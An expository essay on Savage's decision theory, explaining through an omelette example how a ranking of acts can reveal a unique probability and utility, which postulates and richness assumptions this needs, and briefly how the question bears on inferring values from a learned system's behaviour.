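# When observed choices reveal a unique utility function, and how far this holds for learned systems

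## What does it mean for choices to reveal a utility function?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its standard model describes an agent with two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how likely the agent thinks various possibilities are, and utilities measure how much it values each outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Other people can't observe these numbers directly, but they can observe what the agent does, and economists in particular have long hoped to infer the numbers from behaviour.

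In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet a short list of postulates, exactly one probability measure and one utility function will reproduce them, apart from the choice of units for utility. But the proof needs preferences over a very large set of options, most of which no agent will ever face. It is much less settled how much of the result holds when the options are few, or when the agent is a machine-learning system that people can only observe in use.

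### An omelette in two states

Savage (1972, first published 1954) introduces his vocabulary in *The Foundations of Statistics* with a cooking example. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth lies beside it, unbroken. The cook must break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unseen. The outcomes in the table are Savage's, but the utilities in brackets are purely illustrative.

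| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelette (8) |

The two columns are states. A state is a full description of everything relevant that the agent does not control, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. If there were a dozen eggs instead of one, each good or rotten, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain 12 of them.

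An outcome is what the agent ends up with. Savage called it a "consequence" and used the term broadly to include money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and each row of the table represents one act. If two acts have the same outcome in every state, they are the same act.

The cook may also be unsure whether one rotten egg spoils the whole omelette. Savage handles this by adding states. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or wouldn't spoil the omelette, which makes four states. Each act has one definite outcome in each of them. He handles follow-up decisions similarly, by adding acts. If a ruined omelette would leave the cook choosing between toast and a restaurant, then "break into bowl" becomes two acts, one for each fallback. An act can therefore be a whole plan, and Savage treats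 the choice of a plan as a single decision.

To get an expected utility out of the table we need a probability for each state. Suppose the cook gives probability 0.8 to the egg being good. Writing p for the probability, u for the utility and f(s) for the outcome of act f in state s, the formula is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

For the saucer this comes to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. The bowl gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0 and throwing the egg away gets 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so the cook reaches for the saucer. (If he were more than 87.5% sure of the egg, the bowl would win.)

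That calculation went from probabilities and utilities to a choice. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* points out that a real cook would think in roughly the same way: he considers how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and forms his preferences from these. Savage's theorem goes in the opposite direction. It starts from the preference relation, the agent's ranking of all acts, including those it is never offered. A representation of that ranking is a probability p and a utility function u such that, for any two acts f and g, the agent ranks f at least as high as g exactly when EU(f) is at least EU(g). A representation theorem states that every ranking of a certain kind has such a representation.

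### One fit, or many

Some preferences cannot be represented by any utility function. Suppose the cook prefers the saucer to the bowl, the bowl to throwing the egg away, and throwing it away to the saucer. To represent these preferences, the saucer would need a higher utility than itself, which is impossible. Savage wrote that when he caught himself in a circle like this, he felt the same discomfort as when he found that two of his beliefs contradicted each other, and that he never had trouble reversing one of the three preferences.

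Still, it can be too easy to fit a utility function to choices. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes a worry raised by several philosophers that one can remove any circle by describing the options more finely. If "throwing the egg away when the alternative is the bowl" and "throwing the egg away when the alternative is the saucer" count as different options, the circle becomes an ordinary list of four items with a top and a bottom. John Broome's answer is to count two outcomes as different only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. That rule seems sensible, but an observer has to assume it, because the cook's behaviour alone doesn't determine which descriptions to use.

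The well-behaved ranking in the table puts the saucer first, the bowl second and throwing away last. A probability of 0.8 that the egg is good, with the utilities in the brackets, represents this ranking. A probability of 0.5 also represents it if we raise the utility of having no omelette from 0 to 5. The expected utilities are then 8 for the saucer, 7.5 for the bowl and 7 for throwing away, which is the same order. A cook with the second set of numbers is less confident that the egg is good, and would mind losing the omelette less, than a cook with the first set, but we can't tell the two cooks apart from how they rank these three acts.

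We could tell the two cooks apart by offering each a choice between a small prize if the egg is good and the same prize if it is rotten. The first cook would prefer to bet on the egg being good, and the second would be indifferent. The original three acts were too few to reveal this difference, however carefully we observed the cooks' choices among them. Gaifman and Liu note that the preferences in this example constrain the probabilities and utilities without determining them, and that the same is true, with some exceptions, whenever there are only finitely many events. Savage needs a much richer set of acts to get a unique answer.

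This is why "there is a utility function that fits" is a much weaker claim than "only one fits". A function that fits is a compact summary of the ranking we already have. To say what the cook values, or to predict what he will do with an option outside that ranking, we need something closer to the stronger claim.

Even the stronger claim leaves some freedom in which numbers we assign. Suppose we know only that the cook prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one, and a five-egg one to none. The utilities 10, 8 and 0 describe him, but so do 3, 2 and 1, or 1000, 1 and 0. Only the order of these numbers is meaningful, so on this evidence it makes no sense to ask whether he finds five eggs nearly as good as six.

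Suppose he also ranks gambles, and is indifferent between a five-egg omelette for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a six-egg omelette and a 0.2 chance of no omelette. If he maximises expected utility, the utility of the five-egg omelette must be four fifths of the way from that of no omelette to that of the six-egg omelette. Utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for six eggs, five eggs and no omelette fit this preference, but 3, 2 and 1 don't, because they give the gamble an expected utility of 2.6 and the five-egg omelette only 2. Doubling the first set and adding 3 gives 23, 19 and 3, which also fit. In general, if a utility function u fits his preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. If no other function fits, u is unique up to scale, which is what decision theorists normally mean when they call a utility function "unique".

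Temperature scales have the same freedom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give Celsius and Fahrenheit as examples. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, since in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. Likewise, there is no fact about whether the cook likes one outcome twice as much as another. But the ratios between differences in utility do stay the same, as Thoma notes. In both sets of numbers that passed, the step from five eggs to six is a quarter of the step from no omelette to five.

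### What the observer has

Suppose someone watches the cook on a single morning and sees him break the egg into the saucer. If the choice reflects his preferences, the observer learns that he ranks the saucer at least as high as the other two acts, but not whether he prefers the bowl to throwing the egg away. To learn that, the observer would have to see him choose between those two acts when no saucer is available. The observer also sees only one of the states in the table's columns occur.

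Savage explains preference in terms of a disposition to choose, which is different from an observed choice. Loosely, an agent prefers f to g if he *would* decide on f were he made to choose between them with nothing else available. Savage saw that this isn't quite enough, because an agent who is indifferent between two acts also has to pick one. He suggests adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts to see whether it tips the decision, but admits that this partly begs the question, since the tester must already know what counts as a tiny bonus. He was much less willing to rely on introspection, and thought that preference should show up in decisions, at least in principle.

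Savage's theorem needs a preference ranking that goes beyond any disposition we could hope to test in that kitchen. The table contains six different outcomes, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to the two states, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 acts. The ranking must cover all of them, although the cook has only three in front of him. The other 33 include six constant acts, which give the same outcome in both states, and some strange ones, such as an act that gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good.

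How serious this problem is depends on what one takes a preference to be. Thoma distinguishes two common readings of a preference, as a disposition to choose or as a judgement about which option is more worth choosing. If preferences are judgements, it is easy to find options between which someone has no preference. Someone who has lived in Germany all her life may never have asked herself whether she would rather live in Nebraska or Wyoming, and so have no judgement on it. She may well still be disposed to choose one of them if she had to. But the dispositional reading has trouble with choices that nobody could ever face. Broome's example is a choice between an orange and "an apple when the alternative is a banana". If an orange is on offer, the alternative to the apple is not a banana, so nobody can be in a position to make this choice, yet standard theories can require a preference.

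Many economists identify preference with actual choice, so that an agent prefers x to y if and only if it chose x when y was available. Philosophers mostly reject this, arguing that a preference that is identical to a choice cannot explain that choice, and that people sometimes act against their preferences. A more practical objection, for the question of uniqueness, is that this definition leaves preferences undefined for acts that were never offered, which include most of the acts Savage's proof relies on.

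Thoma lists three assumptions needed to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. The agent's choices must mostly reflect its preferences, its preferences must mostly obey the theorem's postulates, and the resulting numbers must match its actual beliefs and desires. The third may be the hardest to defend, because a theorem showing that an agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility doesn't rule out other representations. Some decision theorists, like Savage, treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, so for them there is nothing further to match. Others take utility to be something real, such as strength of desire, and need an extra argument to link it to the theorem's numbers.

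### From Ramsey to trained systems

The idea of inferring beliefs and values from choices goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, to derive both from a person's preferences among gambles. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* calls the theorem there "somewhat incomplete", and for decades few people knew of it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory, which describes consumers through what they buy at given prices and income, without referring to what goes on in their heads. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived numerical utility in their 1944 book on game theory, and the second edition of 1947 added the proof that their axioms yield a utility function unique up to scale. They took the probabilities in each gamble as given. Savage's 1954 book derived both probabilities and utilities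 from a single ranking of acts.

The agents in that literature are people, though Savage mentions animals in passing. A learned system is a different sort of agent, whose training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. In a modern language model, that rule consists of billions of numbers, and engineers can inspect all of them without finding a utility function written down. They may know what they rewarded during training, but the finished policy may not pursue the same thing. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore aims to infer a utility function from the system's behaviour. People want to use that function to check whether the system values what its makers intended and to predict what it will do in untested situations. For both purposes, it matters a great deal whether only one utility function fits the behaviour, because two functions that agree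 on every recorded choice can still differ about untested situations.

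## How does Savage's theorem get probabilities and utilities out of choices?

Savage's proof amounts to a procedure for measuring an agent. First, the agent's choices between bets reveal which events it thinks are more likely. Comparing those events with the results of something like a long run of coin tosses then turns the ranking into probabilities. Finally, the agent's choices between gambles with known probabilities show how much it values each outcome. The seven postulates ensure that these measurements always have a result and that the results never conflict.

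### Seven postulates and a theorem

The notation f ≽ g means that the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g, f ≻ g that it strictly prefers f, and f ~ g that it is indifferent. The letters x and y stand for outcomes, and also for the corresponding constant acts. For an event E, fEh is the act that gives whatever f gives in the states in E and whatever h gives in all other states. So xEy is a bet that pays x if E happens and y if it doesn't. "f ≽ g given E" means that fEh ≽ gEh. P2 ensures that the choice of h doesn't matter.

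| Postulate | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking has no circles. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | A cook who ranks saucer above bowl, and bowl above throwing the egg away, ranks saucer above throwing it away. |
| P2. States in which two acts give the same outcome don't affect how they compare. | fEh ≽ gEh ⇔ fEh′ ≽ gEh′ | Whether he plans tea or coffee for a rainy day doesn't depend on what he will drink if it stays dry. |
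| P3. Learning that an event happened doesn't change which outcomes are better. | if E is not null: xEh ≽ yEh ⇔ x ≽ y | He prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one, rain or shine. |
| P4. The event he would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. | if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′: xAy ≽ xBy ⇔ x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′ | If he would bet a dollar prize on the brown egg and not the white one, he would do the same with a penny. |
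| P5. He isn't indifferent between all outcomes. | x ≻ y for some x and y | He would rather have an omelette than none. |
| P6. A small enough event can't overturn a strict preference, whatever happens in it. | if f ≻ g, then for any x the states divide into E₁, …, Eₙ with xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i | He crosses the street to greet a friend, despite a tiny chance of being run over. |
| P7. If an act is at least as good as every outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. | if f ≽ g(s) given E for every s in E, then f ≽ g given E; likewise with ≼ | If five dollars is at least as good as every prize in a raffle, it is at least as good as a ticket. |

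P2 comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman considering buying a property who thinks the outcome of the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic, except possibly P1, that people accept so readily.

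P3 looks easier to violate. Someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket may prefer the suit, but switch to the racket after learning that the picnic won't be near water. Savage replied that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than just owning a racket. He thought that if we describe outcomes this fully, no news about the world will reverse a preference between them.

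Most of the postulates concern consistency. P2, P3, P4, P7 and the ban on circular preferences in P1 all require an agent with certain preferences to have certain others. Savage mainly wanted to use them as he used logic, to catch inconsistencies in his own decisions. He thought they could also be read as a crude and shallow theory of how people behave. P1 also requires the agent to compare every pair of acts, however strange, which is not a matter of consistency. Savage considered dropping this requirement, but guessed that the theory would lose much of its power and become little more realistic. P5 only excludes agents who are indifferent between all outcomes.

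P6 combines two requirements. The first is that no outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad. Savage observed that anyone who would risk crossing a street to greet a friend doesn't consider their own death infinitely bad. The second is that the states can be divided into events as unlikely as we please, which is a condition on the richness of the states, not on the consistency of the preferences. The cook from the omelette table maximises expected utility but fails this second requirement. He gives the egg a probability of 0.8 of being good, and prefers the saucer (8.6) to the bowl (8.0). His world has only two states, so however we divide them, some part contains the state in which the egg is good. If we change the saucer's outcome in that part to "no omelette", its expected utility drops to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 or less, and his preference reverses. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) make the same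 distinction in *Savage for dummies and experts*, noting that any agent who maximises expected utility, and isn't indifferent to everything, satisfies P1 to P5 but may not satisfy P6.

A mixture like this may be unavoidable. *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making*, written soon after Savage's book, argues that postulates strong enough to guarantee numerical probabilities and utilities are very unlikely to also be plain demands of rationality.

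Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other postulates, which hundreds of researchers had missed while studying and teaching the system. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 Is Redundant”*, corrected the original paper's wording of P5 and P6 and pointed out that the result needs neither.

A short argument shows why P3 is redundant. Suppose an agent ranks x at least as high as y, but prefers y to x given E. Then it prefers yEx (y if E occurs, x otherwise) to x for certain, although neither outcome of yEx is better than x, and this violates P7. Suppose instead that it prefers x to y but is indifferent between them given E. Then it is indifferent between betting on E and betting on an impossible event, and by P4 this holds whatever the prizes. So it is indifferent between all outcomes given E, and by P7 between all acts given E, which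 makes E null. P3 therefore can't fail for an event that isn't null. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of the other six postulates follows from the rest, so no more can be dropped.

Savage's theorem can now be stated in full. If an agent's ranking of all acts satisfies P1 to P7, there is a probability p on events and a utility function u on outcomes such that, for any acts f and g,

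f ≽ g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g).

Only one probability represents the choices this way, and the utility function is unique up to scale. The theorem assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state, and the uniqueness holds only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. The probability is also only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities must add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events. Savage knew of no argument that consistency requires them to add up over infinitely many.

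### Ranking events by betting on them

Savage imagines a man who has just taken two eggs out of his icebox, one brown and one white. To find out which he thinks is more likely to be good, we let him pick one and promise him a dollar if it is good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones either way, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, we say he thinks it at least as likely to be good as the white one. In general, event A is at least as likely as event B for an agent if xAy ≽ xBy, where x is better than y.

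P5 guarantees that there is some prize worth betting for, and P4 guarantees that changing the prize doesn't change which bet a person prefers. If the man picked the brown egg for a dollar and the white egg for a penny, we couldn't say which he thought more likely to win him the prize. Savage admitted that a real person might not think carefully about a penny. He got around this by pretending that thinking takes no effort, which he knew was far from true of complicated decisions.

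The other postulates make this ranking of events behave like a ranking by probability. P1 ensures that it is complete and has no cycles. P2 ensures that if an event D excludes both A and B, then "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D" exactly when A is at least as likely as B. Savage explains this with a consolation prize. The man's guess shouldn't change if we also promise him the dollar in some case where neither guess would have won. Gaifman and Liu note that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proposed the same conditions in 1937.

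A single choice shows only which option the agent likes best, and a follow-up question may not show how he ranks the rest. Suppose a man who feels hot chooses a swim over a shower and a glass of beer. If we then offer him the shower or the beer, the swim he already expects may affect his choice. Savage's colleague W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him whichever he ranked higher. It is then in his interest to rank them truthfully. The same method would work for a long list of bets.

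### Turning the ranking into numbers

A ranking of events doesn't yet give us probabilities. If the man thinks the brown egg more likely to be good than the white one, his probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.3 and 0.1. To tell these apart, we need to compare the eggs with events of known probability.

Ten tosses of a coin can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of heads and tails. Suppose the agent doesn't mind which sequence it bets on, which shows that it considers them equally likely. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so each has probability 1/1,024, or a little under 0.001.

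Now take any event E, such as snow tomorrow. We offer the agent a choice between a prize if E happens and the same prize if the tosses produce one of k listed sequences. If k is small the agent will bet on E, and if k is large it will bet on the coin. Suppose it prefers the bet on E to a bet on 307 sequences, but not to a bet on 308. Then its probability for E is more than 307/1,024 and at most 308/1,024, so it lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. We can find this switching point in about ten choices by starting at 512 sequences and halving the remaining range each time. More tosses give more precision. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences, which narrows the range to less than a millionth.

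This would distinguish the two cooks in the omelette example, who ranked the three original acts identically. The cook who is 80% sure of the egg would prefer a bet on it to a bet on 819 sequences, but not to a bet on 820. The cook who is 50% sure would be indifferent between a bet on the egg and a bet on exactly 512 sequences.

The measurement also explains why only one probability fits. Any probability that agrees with the agent's ranking must divide itself equally among the 1,024 sequences, so it must put E in the same narrow range. As the number of tosses grows, the range shrinks towards a single number. Savage defines the probability of E as this limit. Suppose we have n events, (almost) equally likely, of which exactly one will happen, and let k(E, n) be the largest number of them that we can combine without producing an event more likely than E. Then

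p(E) = lim k(E, n)/n as n grows.

This requires many more states than the two in the egg example. Each state must describe both the egg and the ten coin tosses it is compared with, so there are 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 states, and the agent has to rank acts defined on all of them.

P1 to P5 don't guarantee that a suitable coin exists, so Savage adds P6. Applied to bets, it implies that if A is more likely than B, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that B together with any one of them is still less likely than A. Savage defends this with a coin that the agent chooses, which doesn't have to be fair. If you would rather bet on A than on B, then after enough tosses any particular sequence is so improbable that adding it to B wouldn't change your mind. De Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had assumed that the states divide into arbitrarily many equally likely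 events. Savage thought his condition was easier to accept, although it is logically stronger.

Savage has to construct the equally likely events. To halve an event, he splits it into two main parts and a small remainder, chosen so that adding the remainder to the less likely main part would make it at least as likely as the other. He then moves pieces of the remainder into the two main parts, leaving a new remainder at most half as likely as the old one, and repeats. In the limit the remainder becomes null, and the event is split into two equally likely halves. If we start with the set of all states and halve every event for ten rounds, we get 1,024 equally likely events without tossing a coin.

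Without some condition of this kind, a ranking of events may not agree with any probability, even if it satisfies all of de Finetti's conditions. Gaifman and Liu mention an example in a world of five states.

### Measuring utilities with probabilities

Once we know the agent's probabilities, we can use them to measure its utilities. Savage first proves that, when acts have finitely many outcomes, only the probabilities of those outcomes matter. If two acts both give an omelette with probability 0.6 and toast with probability 0.4, the agent is indifferent between them, even if one depends on the weather and the other on a coin. So we can describe an act as "a 0.6 chance of an omelette, otherwise toast" without saying which event decides the outcome. Savage then follows a proof by von Neumann and Morgenstern.

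In the omelette table, the best outcome is a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash, and the worst is no omelette and five good eggs destroyed. We give these the utilities 1 and 0. To measure the utility of a third outcome, a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, we let the cook choose between having it for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble gives the best outcome if the tosses produce one of k listed sequences, and the worst outcome otherwise. If he prefers the certain outcome when k is 921 but not when k is 922, the third outcome's utility lies between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, or between 0.8994 and 0.9004.

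An outcome's utility is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. P6 guarantees that this probability exists, because it doesn't allow the agent's preference to switch between the outcome and the gamble without passing through indifference. There is only one such probability, because the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome. If finer and finer measurements converge on 0.9, that corresponds to the 9 in the original table, which used a scale from 0 to 10.

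It may not be obvious that numbers measured one outcome at a time should predict choices between whole acts. The proof replaces outcomes with gambles. If the cook breaks the egg into the saucer, he gets a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash if it is good (utility 0.9), and a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash if it is rotten (utility 0.7). We replace the first of these outcomes with a 0.9 chance of the best outcome and the second with a 0.7 chance of it, with the worst outcome making up the rest. The cook is indifferent to each replacement, and P2 ensures that he stays indifferent when we make it inside a larger act. The act has now become a gamble on the best and worst outcomes alone, and his chance of the best is

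0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

By the same steps, breaking the egg into the bowl becomes a 0.80 chance of the best outcome, and throwing it away becomes a 0.64 chance. He prefers a higher chance, so he ranks the acts as before. Each act's chance of the best outcome is its expected utility.

Savage's proof needs only two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers, to fix the zero and the unit of utility, so the agent need not have a best or a worst outcome. Suppose we give the cook's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the six-egg omelette a utility of 1, but he likes a restaurant breakfast even better. If he is indifferent between the omelette for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the restaurant breakfast and the worst outcome, then the restaurant breakfast has a utility of 2, because half of 2 is 1. We can choose only the numbers for the two fixed outcomes, and the agent's preferences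 then determine all the other utilities.

Abdellaoui and Wakker consider this route through gambles roundabout, and give a proof that derives expected utility directly from preferences between acts.

### Acts with infinitely many outcomes

The replacement argument deals with an act's outcomes one by one, so it only works if there are finitely many. That covers nearly every case of practical interest. Savage remarks that even the length of a human life has finitely many possible values if we round it to the nearest microsecond and ignore lives of over a thousand years. But infinite sets of outcomes often simplify the mathematics, so he wanted a theorem that includes them.

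P1 to P6 are not enough for this. Savage describes an agent whose outcomes are numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The agent values an act at the expected number plus a bonus, which is the probability that the number is arbitrarily close to 1. If an act has finitely many outcomes, the largest of them is some distance below 1, so the bonus is zero. Among such acts, the agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

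Let f be an act that gives 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise one of the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on towards 1. Each of these numbers has probability zero, but together they have probability 1/2, which is possible because the agent's probability is only finitely additive. The expected number is 1/2 and the bonus is 1/2, so the agent values f at 1. Let g be the same act with 1/2 in place of the 0. The agent values g at 1.25, so it prefers g to f. But every outcome of g is below 1, so the agent prefers f to getting any one of them for certain, and P7 therefore requires it to rank f at least as high as g.

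P7 excludes such agents, and with it Savage extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many outcomes. When there are finitely many, P7 follows from P1, P2 and P3, so, as Baccelli and Hartmann point out, it adds a restriction only in the infinite case. A version of the theorem limited to finitely many outcomes can therefore drop P7, but then it has to keep P3. With P7, the postulates also imply that utility is bounded, so however good the outcomes get, their utilities stay below some ceiling. Savage didn't foresee this in 1954, and in the 1972 edition he reports that he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn had discovered it, to his surprise.

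### Choices that violate P2

The best-known objections to Savage's theory are choices that violate P2, the sure-thing principle. The economist Maurice Allais published his in 1953, the year before Savage's book. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If the outcomes are decided by drawing one of a hundred tickets, the prizes can be assigned so that both options in the first choice pay a million on the same 89 tickets, and both options in the second pay nothing on those tickets. The two choices are otherwise identical, so by P2 anyone who prefers the certain million in the first should prefer the 11% chance of a million in the second. No utility function can represent both of the common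 preferences, since the first requires 0.11 · u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 · u(5 million) + 0.01 · u(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example raises the same problem for probabilities. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for blue added to both, so these preferences also violate P2. The coin measurement could still be run on such a person, and might give 0.33 for red, 0.25 for green, 0.25 for blue and 0.67 for "green or blue". But 0.25 and 0.25 don't add up to 0.67, so no probability measure agrees with these bets.

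## Which acts and states must exist for the answer to be unique?

An agent can be consistent by Savage's standards, unlike the people in Allais's and Ellsberg's examples, and still have no unique probability or utility function, because its ranking covers too few acts. Savage's proof therefore makes five assumptions about the events, the acts and the ranking. The states must divide into events as small as we like (P6), and infinite unions of events must also be events. Any two acts must combine into a new act that follows one if a given event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Every outcome must have a constant act, and the agent must rank all the resulting acts (P1). The other three assumptions are not among Savage's postulates.

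### Small events and infinite unions

Turning a ranking of events into numerical probabilities requires events as fine as long sequences of coin tosses. P6 therefore requires infinitely many states, and every event with positive probability must be divisible. Suppose the cook tosses coins only if the egg is rotten, to decide who goes to the shop. "The egg is good" is then a single state that no toss divides. If he thinks it 80% likely, he would rather bet on it than on any event in which the egg is rotten. If all his bets pay the same dollar prize, any probability above 0.5 that the egg is good fits them equally well.

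But if he thinks the egg is only 30% likely to be good, he finds a bet on the egg about as attractive as a bet on three sevenths of the toss sequences. With enough tosses, this comparison fixes the probability at 0.3. His states violate P6 in both cases, so a unique probability does not require P6.

Savage uses the assumption about infinite unions when he halves an event. He divides the event into two main parts and a remainder, then shifts pieces of the remainder into the main parts round by round. Some of the remainder may be left after any finite number of rounds, so he takes one half to be everything that enters the first main part over infinitely many rounds. This requires the union of an infinite sequence of events to be an event. A family of events closed under complements and such unions is called a sigma-algebra, while an algebra need only be closed under complements and finite unions.

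Gaifman and Liu explain that Savage uses the sigma-algebra assumption twice, first to split events into two equally probable parts and later, when he measures utilities, to find an event with exactly the probability he needs. He found the assumption peculiar because he didn't require probabilities to add up over infinitely many events, but he saw no way to avoid it.

Kopylov objects in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* that requiring the events to form a sigma-algebra demands too much of the agent's imagination. The events that a finite number of coin tosses can settle, such as "at least two heads in the first five", form an algebra. The smallest sigma-algebra containing them also includes "heads comes up infinitely often", as well as sets that take far longer chains of infinite operations to construct. No countable limit on the length of the chain is enough to cover all these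 sets. An agent must conceive of these events before it can rank acts that depend on them.

### Cutting and pasting acts

For any acts f and g and any event E, the combined act fEg (f in E, g elsewhere) must also exist. Savage never states this, but his proof uses it throughout. A bet combines two constant acts, and P2 compares combined acts that are identical outside some event. The argument for expected utility replaces an act's outcomes one at a time, so the ranking has to include every intermediate act.

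We can form nine acts from the three rows of the omelette table by pairing any outcome in the "good" column with any outcome in the "rotten" column. One of the nine gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash. With the earlier numbers, this act is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. The real cook can't perform it, because he would need to know whether the egg was rotten before breaking it, but its outcomes are at least clear.

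If the cook ranked only the three original rows, he would satisfy P2 whatever order he put them in, because no two of the rows have the same outcome in any state.

### Arriving by plane on a cancelled flight

Of the 36 possible acts in the omelette problem, cutting and pasting the rows produced only nine. The other 27 come from the assumption that every outcome has a constant act. Each of these 27 acts gives at least one outcome in a state where it can't occur. They include all six constant acts, because no outcome appears in both columns. For example, the constant act that yields a six-egg omelette would require the cook to make a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one.

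Gaifman and Liu give a more ordinary example. Someone has to travel to a nearby city by plane or train. He decides to fly, but finds at the airport that the flight has been cancelled. If the flight had left as usual, the outcome would have been something like "arrived by plane at a certain time", which is impossible if the flight is cancelled. Savage's proof nevertheless requires an act that gives this outcome, or one with the same utility, whether or not the flight is cancelled, and it requires the traveller to rank that act against taking the train.

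The proof uses constant acts to measure utilities, because the certain outcome that the agent compares with a gamble is a constant act. Measuring probabilities requires only two constant acts, one preferred to the other, which are enough to set up every bet in the coin measurement.

The economist Peter Fishburn observed in 1970 that Savage's proof needs a constant act for every outcome, but that two states may have no possible outcomes in common. Gaifman and Liu also list Duncan Luce and David Krantz (1971), Shafer in *Savage Revisited* (1986), and Joyce (1999) among those who noted the difficulty. Some philosophers consider it the main problem with Savage's result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

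Savage's defence of P3, which relies on describing outcomes fully, makes the problem worse because the more an outcome's description includes, the fewer states it can occur in. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out that a constant act in Savage's picnic example would have to give the racket's owner the enjoyment of a swim while she sits on the beach watching her friends.

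One possible solution is to replace each outcome with a sum of money that the agent values equally, since money can be paid in any state. Gaifman and Liu doubt that this equivalence is clear when the cook's task is to finish an omelette. They also think the replacement gives up one of the theory's main attractions, that it can be used to evaluate outcomes other than money and goods.

We could also ask the cook to imagine a miracle. He probably can, but he has to take it seriously enough to compare it with his real breakfast options. An observer has a harder problem, because nobody can offer the cook a choice between the miracle and those options.

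### A ranking without gaps

P1 requires the agent to rank all of these acts. The egg and ten coin tosses gave 2,048 states, so with six outcomes there are 6²⁰⁴⁸ acts, a number with 1,594 digits. With a sigma-algebra and P6, there are infinitely many acts and at least as many states as real numbers.

The measurements depend on completeness because each one involves finding the point where the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose an agent would rather bet on snow than on 250 of the 1,024 toss sequences, and would rather bet on 350 sequences than on snow, but for numbers in between it neither prefers one bet nor is indifferent. Then any probability of snow between 0.244 and 0.342 fits its preferences. More tosses won't narrow this range, because the agent's preferences are incomplete there.

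### What the proof can do without

In their 2018 paper, Gaifman and Liu remove two of the five assumptions. Their first theorem concerns an agent whose ranking of events by likelihood satisfies de Finetti's conditions and the version of P6 for events. They show that exactly one finitely additive probability p represents this ranking, even if the events form only an algebra. What they lose is exactness. Under Savage's assumptions, every event A contains an event with exactly a third of A's probability, or any other fraction ρ. Without the sigma-algebra, for any ε > 0 we can only be sure that A contains an event B with

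(ρ − ε) · p(A) ≤ p(B) ≤ ρ · p(A).

The proof only needs to make the remainder small enough, not eliminate it. It splits the set of all states into two main parts and a remainder, then splits each main part the same way, and so on. Ten rounds give 1,024 main parts and 1,023 remainders. Gaifman and Liu show how to shrink all the remainders together until their union is less likely than any given event of positive probability. They then add these remainders to one of the main parts. This leaves 1,024 events so nearly equally likely that any r + 1 of them are together at least as likely as any r. Savage had already shown that a unique probability follows if such divisions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of parts.

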